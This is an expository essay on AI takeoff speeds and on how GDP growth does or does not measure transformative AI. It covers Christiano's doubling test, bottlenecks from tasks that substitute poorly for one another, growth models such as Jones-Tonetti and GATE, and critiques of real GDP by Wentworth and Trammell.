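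Whether a takeoff counts as slow may also depend on how output is measured. Christiano expected takeoff to be fast on some reasonable measures and slow on others, depending on how they valued AI research relative to other intellectual work. Suppose that over four years the output of ordinary goods and services rises from 100 to 150, while research done by AI systems grows from almost nothing. Valuing that research at what similar work earns in other fields might add 10, bringing world output to 160. Valuing it at what the resulting AI will eventually be worth might add 60, bringing world output to 210, and only then would output have doubled. The higher valuation could also make the one-year doubling come sooner, but Christiano thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely if "alien accountants" valued everything on Earth by its future returns. Forecasters chose GDP partly to avoid arguments over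 definitions, but in this case they would still disagree about how to price AI research.

Public forecasts have moved in the same direction as Christiano's. Alexander reported in 2022 that forecasters put the chance of a slow takeoff at 69%, down about four points after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky. By April 2025, the 221 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) put it at 57%.

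Many of the forecasters behind that 57% probably assumed that explosive growth will happen at some point and forecast only the order of the doublings. On the same site, WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether output would double over any four years before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A slow takeoff before 2050 requires such a doubling, so it can't be more likely than the doubling itself. The two questions drew different groups of forecasters, which may also explain some of the gap.

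### Precedents from the invention of farming

The same test can be applied to doubling times of any length by asking whether output ever doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years. Christiano chose a ratio of four partly because he thought such an acceleration would be faster than any in the historical record. AI Impacts checked this against a series of estimates of gross world product, mostly from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and found two apparent exceptions.

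World output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and it had never before doubled within four thousand years. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, apparently having never before doubled within 24,000 years. The second case is less certain because the record is so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate from the growth rate just before the period, at which output would have taken about 45,000 years to double. Agriculture began during those six thousand years, in about 9000 BCE.

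The industrial revolution isn't on the list, because growth sped up gradually enough for doublings of intermediate length to come in between. The three centuries after 1300 nearly qualify, since output doubled then but hadn't in the previous 1,200 years. However, output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, and it had doubled during an earlier 1,200-year period, so the doubling after 1300 was partly a recovery.

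Of the two transitions used to define the scale of transformative AI, farming looks like a fast takeoff and industry like a slow one. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong about the historical record, though he suspected that better data would make the ancient accelerations look less abrupt, which is plausible given how rough the early figures are. The precedents undermine the claim that a fast takeoff would break every historical pattern, but they are much weaker evidence that one is likely, because a doubling that took a thousand years gave people about forty generations to adjust.

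### A "slow" takeoff that finishes first

The word "slow" has caused much confusion. Nick Bostrom used it for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test could go from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling in about five years, which is moderate in Bostrom's terms.

Christiano thinks a slow takeoff would bring bigger effects from AI than a fast one, and bring them earlier. Suppose that in one world AI starts to speed up growth in 2030, output doubles by 2034 and then doubles again within a year. In another, AI has little effect until 2045, when output doubles in a single year. The first takeoff is the slow one, and it ends ten years before the fast one starts. Yudkowsky called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous, because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects of AI to come later, counting from today. Both claims can be true,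 because Christiano was counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, and people who disagree about takeoff may also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the forum writer Raemon admits having long assumed that a slow takeoff would take longer. Raemon now weakly expects it to take less time, because in a gradual takeoff AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in an abrupt one nobody seriously applies AI to that work until near the end. Raemon worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and conclude that they have plenty of time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

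The term "smooth" would avoid that mistake, but it doesn't describe what the doubling test measures. AI output that grows tenfold every year grows smoothly, but the takeoff is still fast. One reader of Raemon's post wanted a phrase more like "slow doubling before faster doubling", which is clumsy but accurate.

### An economy that keeps AI out

The doubling test measures AI's effect on the economy, so laws can change the result even if the AI stays the same. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will stop AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine unless it is politically revolutionary. The world might then have very capable AI tools for years without anyone getting much richer. Alexander attributes a similar view to Yudkowsky, who said, apparently in earnest, that AI might destroy the world before the average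 person could buy a self-driving car.

If AI improves steadily for twenty years while regulation holds world growth at 3%, output doubles in neither four years nor one, and the test gives no result as long as the rules last. If governments then repeal the rules all at once, or an AI becomes powerful enough to ignore them, output could double in one year with no four-year doubling before it. This would count as a fast takeoff, even though AI capability built up over two decades.

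A defender of the test could accept that result. Christiano's prediction was about AI's impact. He expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world where "everyone is already freaking out". If the law has kept AI out of ordinary life, most people may be no more alarmed than they are now, and calling the takeoff slow would be misleading.

A slow takeoff matters for several reasons, and regulation can make some of them apply without the others. The public might notice little, but researchers would still have had twenty years to study increasingly capable systems. The post also argues that the forces that keep AI out of housing are unlikely to keep it out of AI safety research. Anyone deciding how much of that research to finish in advance would want to know about those twenty years, which would be hidden if the takeoff were simply classified as fast.

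Some critics go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to growth as a measure of takeoff speed in general, and Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until AI kills everyone. A reader of the post about regulation made a milder objection, pointing out that GDP hadn't shown computers replacing typists and asking which statistics would have. A count of typists' jobs would have been an obvious choice, but it doesn't measure the rest of the economy.

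## How a slow-growing sector limits measured growth

As AI improves, measured growth in world output could stay low if stagnant sectors like hairdressing came to take up most of spending. This could happen even if every firm were legally free to use AI and adopted it at once.

The economist Benjamin Jones illustrated this shift with farming in a review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. In 2018, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine. Such productivity has made corn cheap, and agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing has also become much cheaper, with the number of calculations a dollar buys growing by more than 30% a year. Jones argued that products tend to disappear from GDP as industries get good at making them, while work that stays expensive, such as mending a broken window or limb, takes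 up more of the total.

### Weights that move

Divide the economy into a fast sector and a slow one. Over a short period, growth in real output is

g = s_F × g_F + s_S × g_S

where g_F and g_S are the growth rates of the two sectors' quantities, and s_F and s_S are their shares of spending. With fixed shares, a fast sector that grew at a steady rate would raise total output at a steady rate for ever, even if the slow one stood still.

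Spending shares usually change, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how. When the price of one product falls by 1% relative to another, people buy about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is above one, the extra purchases outweigh the lower price, and the product's share of spending grows. The share stays the same if σ is exactly one and shrinks if σ is below one.

If σ = 0.5 and the fast sector doubles its output while the slow sector's output stays the same, the fast sector's relative price must fall to a quarter of its earlier level before people will buy everything it produces. With twice the quantity sold at a quarter of the price, spending on the fast sector halves relative to spending on the slow one. The table shows an economy in which each sector starts with half of spending and the fast sector doubles its output every year.

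| Year | Fast sector's output | Its share of spending | Total real output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.1% |

The fast sector's growth never slows. After ten years, the sector produces over a thousand times as much as it did at the start, but total output has not quite doubled and has almost stopped growing.

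### The formula for the cap

Economists usually model buyers like these with a function in which σ stays constant. If F and S are the quantities the two sectors produce, total output Y is

Y = [a_F × F^((σ−1)/σ) + a_S × S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a_F and a_S are constants that reflect how much buyers want each product. In a competitive market, the slow sector's share of spending is

s = a_S × (S/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

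When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As F grows without limit, the fast sector's term therefore shrinks to zero, and output approaches a_S^(σ/(σ−1)) × S. Dividing that by starting output and substituting s gives the cap on measured growth, the most that output can ever rise while the slow sector stands still:

highest output / starting output = s^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the cap is 1/s. If the fast sector starts with 5% of spending, the slow one has 95%, and output can rise by at most a factor of 1/0.95, a gain of 5.3% in total. If the fast sector starts with half of spending, output can at most double in total.

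In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply the same formula to the tasks that go into production. They call complementary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest of them limits total output. They calculate that if AI became infinitely productive at everything software now does, which is about 2% of American GDP, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ = 0.5. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer, the gain would be larger, because they take such work to be a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, their preferred value, they put that gain at 18%, though the formula gives a figure closer to 19%.

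| Share of spending that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The figures are the factors by which total output can rise. They depend far more on σ when AI takes over most of the economy than when it takes over a little. Infinite software can raise output only modestly whether σ is 0.3 or 0.75, but the figure for automating 95% of the economy is more than two thousand times larger at 0.75 than at 0.3.

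The formula holds the slow sector's output fixed, but that output grows if AI puts programmers out of work and they retrain as nurses. In the simplest case, where labour is the only input and everyone is equally good at both jobs, the exponent changes from σ/(σ−1) to 1/(σ−1). Automating half the economy at σ = 0.5 then quadruples output instead of doubling it. Output still rises only once and then levels off. If the slow sector also improves by, say, 1% a year, total growth eventually settles at about 1%. The formula also leaves out new goods, which can give people something else to spend their savings on.

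### Met late, or never met

At σ = 0.5, output can grow 30% a year for ten years, a 13.8-fold rise, only if the slow sector starts with no more than about 7% of spending. At σ = 0.3 the limit is 0.2%, and at σ = 0.75 it is 42%. If all displaced workers can move into the slow sector, the limit at σ = 0.5 rises to about 27%.

A single year of 30% growth is much less demanding, because output has to rise by a factor of only 1.3. At σ = 0.5, the slow sector allows this if it has less than 77% of spending, but the whole rise has to come within one year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* responds to the view that bottlenecks rule out explosive growth by arguing that they often allow a large one-off gain, which produces very fast growth while it lasts if automation happens quickly enough. The economy in the first table grows by 33% in its first year, which meets Davidson's threshold, but its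 growth is back to 3% by the fifth year.

A cap therefore limits how far output can rise, and whether growth reaches a given threshold depends on how long the rise takes. If AI raises output by half over twenty years, it adds about two percentage points a year to growth. The world economy then grows at around 5% a year, and a forecaster who uses the 30% threshold will never record transformative AI, even though AI has become infinitely productive at a third of everything people pay for.

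If a slow-growing sector permanently caps growth below the threshold, a forecast of explosive growth is wrong whatever date it gives. By contrast, if governments ban AI from offices until 2040 and growth then takes off, a forecast of explosive growth in 2030 is wrong only about the date. An observer may be unable to tell the two cases apart for a long time, since growth is near 3% in both.

The doubling test can fail in a similar way. A four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling multiplies output by four. This requires the slow sector to have at most a quarter of spending at σ = 0.5, and at most 4% at σ = 0.3. If the cap is below two and the slow sector barely grows, output may never double in four years or in one, so the test can't classify the takeoff. If the cap is between two and four, output might double over four years and then level off. Observers would call that a slow takeoff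 even though output would never double in one year.

Cotra's assumption of full adoption removes delays but leaves the cap in place. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive AI for cognitive work, otherwise almost the same as Cotra's "virtual human", would add 19% to output in total. Output wouldn't come close to doubling in four years, however eagerly firms adopted it. Cotra could fairly reply that millions of virtual scientists would soon invent robots for the remaining work. The calculation leaves out inventions, so settling that question requires a model of growth over time.

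### Eighty years of weak links

Jones and Tonetti built such a model. In it, machines and people can fully replace each other within each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. But the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Research also consists of tasks, so automation leads to more ideas. Those ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks.

They fitted the model to American data. Output per unit of input in private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines on tasks already automated, productivity growth would have been 87% lower. On this account, economies grow mainly by moving more tasks to machines, and even infinitely good machines on the tasks automated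 by 1950 wouldn't have produced the growth that occurred.

The future then depends on how fast machines improve and on whether they eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti simulate two speeds:

- If machines keep improving as they have in private business, growth in output per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. By 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
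- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

For each speed, they also simulate three endings: machines take over every task by some date, take over ever more tasks without quite finishing, or leave 3% of tasks to people permanently. If 3% stay human, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. That is well below today's growth, even though machines do the other 97% of tasks almost without limit. Yet in the slower simulation, growth is virtually the same in all three cases for the next 75 years, so a forecaster during that time couldn't tell from the growth figures whether a year of 30% growth would come late or never.

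How far growth eventually accelerates depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly automation and research reinforce each other. In the case where machines never quite finish, growth explodes if Φ is above one. If it is below one, growth per person settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year. The computer industry's record implies a Φ of about 2. Private business gives 0.95, so growth would very slowly approach 19% a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%, and 0.98 would give 49%, so tiny errors in the data would move the world from one side of Cotra's range to the other. The authors' estimates aren't that precise. In a version from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.40, which meant an eventual explosion even on the historical pattern.

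Their forecasts for the next few decades have been steadier. The January version put incomes in 2060 at 19% above trend, and the March version put them at 13%. Charles Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put them at 15% in the slow case, though growth in the fast case had gone up to 13% a year by 2040.

The weakest part of the data is the share of tasks that machines do. Nobody publishes this figure, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them each year. They call this their "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines did a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was half as fast, the machines' lead of 3.6 points a year could be as small as 0.1 points.

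### GATE and 20% growth from partial automation

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached very different results with a model called GATE. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. For growth above 30% a year, AI must be able to do 50–70% of tasks. They had expected such fast growth only near full automation, and were surprised to find it much earlier.

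GATE has bottlenecks too. Its default substitution parameter between tasks, ρ, is −0.65, which the usual conversion, σ = 1/(1−ρ), turns into about 0.61. Most of the growth comes from the supply of workers. Raising a person takes two decades, but investors can add AI workers as fast as they can buy chips, and in GATE they buy enormous numbers of chips.

The formula for the cap gives a rough idea of how 30% automation could be enough, though GATE itself is more complicated. At σ = 0.61, making 30% of the economy infinitely productive raises output by about 73%, which is 20% a year if spread over three years but less than 2% a year over thirty. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, the same automation raises output by only about 17%, or 5% a year over three years.

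Potlogea and Ho don't take GATE's dates literally. Its default settings predict growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, when the $500 billion Stargate project was considered huge. They aren't sure why investors disagree with the model by so much, but investors may see something important that it leaves out.

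They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change jobs. With these obstacles, growth when AI can do 40% of tasks falls to 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. GATE leaves out the difficulty of building robots for manual work and the time firms take to adopt technology, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out general productivity growth, which would speed it up. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be confident either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

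The investment figures are a good reason to distrust GATE's timing, because the fast growth in the model depends on that investment. They matter less for its other result, that a partly automated economy can grow very fast for a while. That result depends only on a moderate σ and rapid automation.

### How easily one task replaces another

The two models differ first in the value they assume for σ. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two recent studies with ranges of 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates are for a whole economy, where firms can respond to high wages by automating new tasks. Substitution between tasks must be harder, so the estimates are an upper limit for σ in the model. On this evidence, 0.3 is easier to defend than GATE's 0.61, which would be near the top of the range even if the estimates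 applied directly to tasks.

But the evidence doesn't determine σ very precisely. In January, Jones and Tonetti cited much of the same literature in support of 0.5. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their model, reports that a later version uses 0.2. That would explain a figure in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises a new article by Charles Jones. In that summary, replacing all cognitive labour still raises GDP by 19%, although cognitive labour is half of the economy's inputs instead of a third. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2 because the lower σ offsets the larger share.

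Spending on computers is a more direct test. If σ were above one, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on computing as it got cheaper. Payments for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% of American private business income during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but have since fallen to 3%. Meanwhile, the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of tens of millions. This is strong evidence that computing and the rest of the economy are complements. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the computers of that period mostly got better at tasks they already did.

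Machines can avoid a falling share of income if they keep taking on new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which cheaper machines lower capital's share of income, as with computers, while the automation of new tasks raises it. In the model, automation has the larger effect, even when tasks are complements, because machines improve as quickly at newly automated tasks as at old ones. Production eventually depends entirely on capital. The low estimates of σ are then correct but matter little for growth, because no sector stays slow for long.

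### Whether any task stays human

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport.

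The tasks in these examples may stay human for different reasons. Rewiring a house is hard for a machine because houses differ and robots are clumsy, and engineers are working on both problems. A footballer's job may stay human because fans want to watch people play, which better robots wouldn't change. But sport is a small part of the economy, and a small human sector allows a great deal of growth before it becomes a constraint. If tasks like these make up 1% of spending, then at σ = 0.5 the rest of the economy could raise output a hundredfold, enough for more than seventeen years of growth at 30%. At σ = 0.3, there would be room for seven years. A lasting cap of this sort would eventually end the boom, but it wouldn't prevent the world from meeting any of the thresholds.

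The important question is therefore how long people will keep doing the large, practical jobs. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He also expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires. He relies on a trend measured by the evaluation group METR, in which AI completes longer and longer tasks, and makes the large assumption that physical work will follow the same pattern. Charles Jones's slides give self-driving cars as the counterexample, where progress has been slow even though a driverless car won a race across the desert in 2005, more than twenty years ago.

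*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises how Jones and Tonetti model invention. In their model, a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. But a task that held back the whole economy would be very profitable to automate, so inventors would concentrate on it. The model also has no separate category for AI that improves AI, or for digital workers whose numbers grow with investment. Coey concedes that listing such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

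According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), new work by Davidson and colleagues finds that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the weak-links argument to AI research itself. If AI can't do some essential part of the research, progress slows as people become the limiting factor.

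Conversable Economist repeats Charles Jones's observation that electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet all left America's long-run growth rate unchanged. That record is a reason to hesitate before predicting that the next invention will be different, but an economist in 1700 could have used the same argument to rule out 3% growth. Growth later reached that rate because productivity improved in so many parts of the economy that the remaining slow sectors couldn't hold it back. AI would have to be similarly broad to raise growth again, and none of the inventions on Jones's list could do most of the tasks that people do.

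Even full automation of human work might leave other limits, such as land, energy and raw materials. Bayesian Investor accepts this but argues that σ for human tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the bottleneck. The post also argues that dementia care may well resist automation but isn't needed to expand Elon Musk's companies. The haircut argument may therefore not apply to the whole of GDP. Consumers who have enough shirts spend their savings on haircuts and nursing, but a firm building robot factories spends its money on more robots and factories, and GDP includes that investment. If AI companies and governments do much of the world's spending, measured growth could pass 30% while nurses and barbers work exactly as they do now. If households still do most of the spending, the price of services such as haircuts will continue to hold measured growth down.

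## New goods and what real GDP does not measure

Even in a fully automated economy, real GDP might be a poor measure of how powerful the technology had become. Real GDP is a particular kind of average, and it can behave strangely when the things people buy change a great deal. Its growth might therefore not explode even if robots learned to cut hair, rewire houses and do every other job as well as people, so that no human task held the economy back.

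### Transistors at 1960 prices

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that sixfold, the approximate growth in American real GDP since 1960, seemed far too low. He guessed that his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. By that reckoning, output should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

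Wentworth illustrated the gap with a hypothetical economy that makes only apples and brass. At first each costs $1 a unit, and people consume three units of each. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit, and people consume 15 units of brass but still three of apples.

| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Output multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 3 |
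| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 1.36 |

Transistors are a more extreme example than brass. Wentworth estimated that their price has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960, and he considered that conservative. At 1960 prices, the transistors on one modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. At recent prices, all the transistors in the world in 1960 would be worth almost nothing, and the huge increase in their number since then adds little to real GDP growth. He concluded that real GDP "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized", such as housing.

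Some forecasters argue that AI will probably arrive smoothly because output grew smoothly through earlier technological revolutions. Wentworth thought this smooth growth was almost no evidence. Even after a massive jump in AI, he argued, statisticians would calculate growth at prices from after the jump, when most of the total would come from goods and services that AI hadn't made cheap, such as paintings by the old masters, which AI can't produce more of.

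### Fixed and chained prices

The choice of which year's prices to use can greatly change a measured growth rate. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated US economic growth in 1998 using the prices of four different years.

| Prices used | American growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

Measured at 1970 prices, US GDP growth passed Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth during the dot-com boom. Products whose prices fall fastest are usually those whose quantities grow fastest, so using old prices gives computers a lot of weight.

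American statisticians gave up fixed prices in 1996, partly for this reason. They now calculate growth for each pair of neighbouring years and multiply the results together, a method called chaining. For each pair,

chained growth = √(growth at the earlier year's prices × growth at the later year's prices)

where growth means the factor by which output multiplies. For apples and brass, that is √(3 × 1.36), or about 2.02.

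The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* illustrates the advantage of chain weighting with an economy that spends half its money on computers and half on oranges. If the output of computers grows 10% a year and the output of oranges stays the same, chained growth is a steady 5%. At fixed prices, growth would rise gradually towards 10% as computers made up more of the total, even though the spending shares and the growth rate of each good had not changed.

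Wentworth acknowledged that the official American figures are chained and thought his conclusion still held over long periods, but it holds less well for a sudden jump. With chaining, the brass breakthrough doubles real output in the year it happens, which would count as a one-year doubling in Christiano's test. Wentworth noted that fast growth in one sector can raise chained GDP for a few years, until the price of its output has fallen too far. A leap in AI could therefore show up clearly in the figures if people were already spending a lot on what AI produced. Later leaps in the same products would add less and less to measured growth.

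### What one more unit is worth

A reader replied under Wentworth's post that breakthroughs like the transistor deserve a low weight. The reader's example was wine made in 2058, which nobody can produce today at any price but which will be cheap in 2058. Measured by the fall in production cost, this is one of the greatest revolutions imaginable, but it won't make 2058 a strange year. On this view, a breakthrough matters according to how much buyers gain from having a little more of the good, which its price roughly measures.

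The reader also denied that the least revolutionized goods always dominate real GDP. Wentworth's rule holds only when σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one. When σ is above one, a good takes a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper, and it can dominate real GDP however far its cost has fallen. When σ is exactly one, real GDP measures welfare perfectly in the reader's simple model.

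Wentworth answered that a price reflects the value of the last unit people buy, which can be tiny even if the good has changed their lives. He also said he was claiming only that nobody could tell from the GDP curve whether a technological revolution had happened. He seems to be right about computers, since businesses have not spent a growing share of their income on them as they got cheaper. But as the reader points out, the trillionth transistor really is worth very little, which is a good reason not to call this an error in the statistics.

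The two agreed on a more serious limitation of real GDP. Prices show what people would pay for slightly more or less of each good, so real GDP can measure improvement over a short period. But prices show much less about how a whole way of life in 2021 compares with one in 1960.

### When the order of inventions matters

The economist Philip Trammell thinks this limitation is much worse than most economists realise. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026), he accepts that real GDP is a good guide for comparing countries or centuries. Someone about to be dropped into a random country or century should hope for one with high GDP. But the same rule can fail when comparing possible futures. Trammell argues that, given two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

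The argument depends on how people's spending changes as they get richer. A person has homothetic preferences if, at given prices, doubling their budget would make them buy twice as much of everything. If everyone had the same homothetic preferences, rich and poor people would spend the same share of their budgets on food, travel and every other good. Growth in real consumption would then equal growth in an index of how well off everyone was. Nobody's preferences are like this. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving.

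Unless people share homothetic preferences, real GDP is path-dependent, which means that growth between two dates depends on the order of events in between. If abundant food leads people to spend a larger share of their money on films, growth in film output adds more to GDP when it comes after the growth in food output than before it.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined a second version of American history that matches the real one exactly in 1950 and again in 2025. In between, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Trammell said that even with perfect measurement, a suitable reordering could make total real growth any number. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". The interviewer, Anson Ho, objected that physicists also use quantities that depend on the route between two states, such as the work done. This is a fair point about the word "quantity",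 but as Ho said, it doesn't affect Trammell's claim.

Wentworth's satirical *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth* (2024) gives a case that anyone can check by hand. Good A starts at $1 and good B at $10, and people buy ten units of A and one of B. One change then follows each year:

| Change from the year before | Chained output multiplies by |
|---|---|
| People switch to one unit of A and ten of B | 5.05 |
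| The prices swap, so that A costs $10 and B costs $1 | 1 |
| People go back to ten units of A and one of B | 5.05 |
| The prices swap back | 1 |

The economy ends exactly where it began, but chained GDP has grown by about 2,450%. GDP measured at fixed prices would show no growth over the full cycle. A real economy is unlikely to repeat this cycle because, as one reader pointed out, traders could buy each good when it was cheap and sell it when it was expensive, which would flatten the price swings. They couldn't do that with services or with goods that spoil.

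Statisticians could in principle address many of the more familiar complaints about GDP, such as its omission of home cooking and free apps. The GDP-B project, for example, uses surveys to estimate the value of free apps. Trammell regards these as measurement problems. Even if all of them were solved, real GDP would still depend on the order of events.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use an example with two goods to show how an invention can make people better off but slow GDP growth. At first people consume only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and once there are a reasonable number of quartets, the supply of performances grows by 1% a year.

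The utility that people get from an amount c of either good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1−θ), with θ above one

where ū is a ceiling and c̄ is a constant that makes utility zero when c is zero. However much food people have, they never get more than ū from it. As food becomes abundant, another meal is worth less and less to them, and they spend more of their money on music. GDP growth is then an average of 5% and 1%, and the weight on 1% keeps rising.

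With θ = 2 and plenty of both goods, the model behaves like the two-sector economy with σ = 0.5. Starting from the year in which people spend equal amounts on each, growth slows as follows:

| Years later | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

In the version in Trammell's essay, the quartets don't reduce food production, so people have music in addition to the food they would have had anyway, and are better off in every year. But if nobody had invented the quartet, real GDP would have kept growing at 5% and would eventually have been higher by an arbitrarily large factor.

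Trammell extends the example to show that real GDP is path-dependent. If the musicians later stop playing, real GDP falls even further. People then have only food, and exactly as much of it as in a world that never had quartets, but their measured output is much lower.

The example depends on output of the new good growing more slowly than output of the old one. Many new goods don't fit this pattern. Trammell mentions semiconductors, whose output has grown much faster than that of musical performances. He gives two reasons why an economy that invents more might still grow more slowly. First, researchers have to divide their time among more goods. A fixed number of researchers who could raise productivity by 5% a year in one good might manage only 2.5% in each of two, or 1% in each of five. Second, firms often get better at making something by making a lot of it, which they can't do while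 it is new and expensive.

The argument about researchers is weaker for a world with advanced AI, because the number of researchers wouldn't be fixed. If AI systems increased the total amount of research faster than the number of goods, there would be more research per good, and each good could improve faster than before.

### Every good free and growth unchanged

Trammell's other model is more extreme, because every good in it eventually becomes free and unlimited. The goods are numbered, and at time t every good up to number t is free. The price of each later good is its number minus t, so good 10 costs 1 at time 9, 0.5 at time 9.5 and nothing from time 10 onwards. People get utility of 1 − e^(−x) from x units of a good, so no single good can give them utility above one. With the budget Trammell gives them, they buy a good only during the last unit of time before it becomes free, buying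 −ln(i) units when its price is i.

The calculation below follows one good as its price falls towards zero. The fourth column compares spending on it with average spending per good, counting only the goods people are paying for at the time.

| Time until the good is free | Quantity each person buys | Growth in quantity, per unit of time | Relative spending | Growth × relative spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
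| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1,055% | 0.38 | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 289% | 1.39 | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 434% | 0.92 | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2,171% | 0.18 | 400% |

Just before a good becomes free, its output explodes, but people spend so little on it that it adds no more to GDP growth than any other good. Real GDP therefore grows forever at a constant rate of 400% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, and if it is 133 years, growth is about 3% a year, about the same as today.

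Trammell uses books as an example. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so in a sense its output is already infinite. Readers instead spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

In the model, spending on each good rises and then falls. Trammell cites research by James Bessen that found this pattern in several important industries, and tentatively guesses that something similar helps to explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since families became smaller. Growth in world output, which had come mostly from making more copies of one thing, the human body, has since come largely from new kinds of goods. If so, that is a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive growth that extrapolate from the whole twelve-thousand-year record.

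*Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) explains steady GDP growth with a constant number of new goods each year, without requiring output or variety to grow exponentially. *Inequality and Measured Growth* (Oberfield, 2023) describes an economy in which slower measured productivity growth is a misleading guide to how fast welfare is improving. Ordinary price statistics don't fully capture the benefit when a good gets cheaper before a household starts to buy it.

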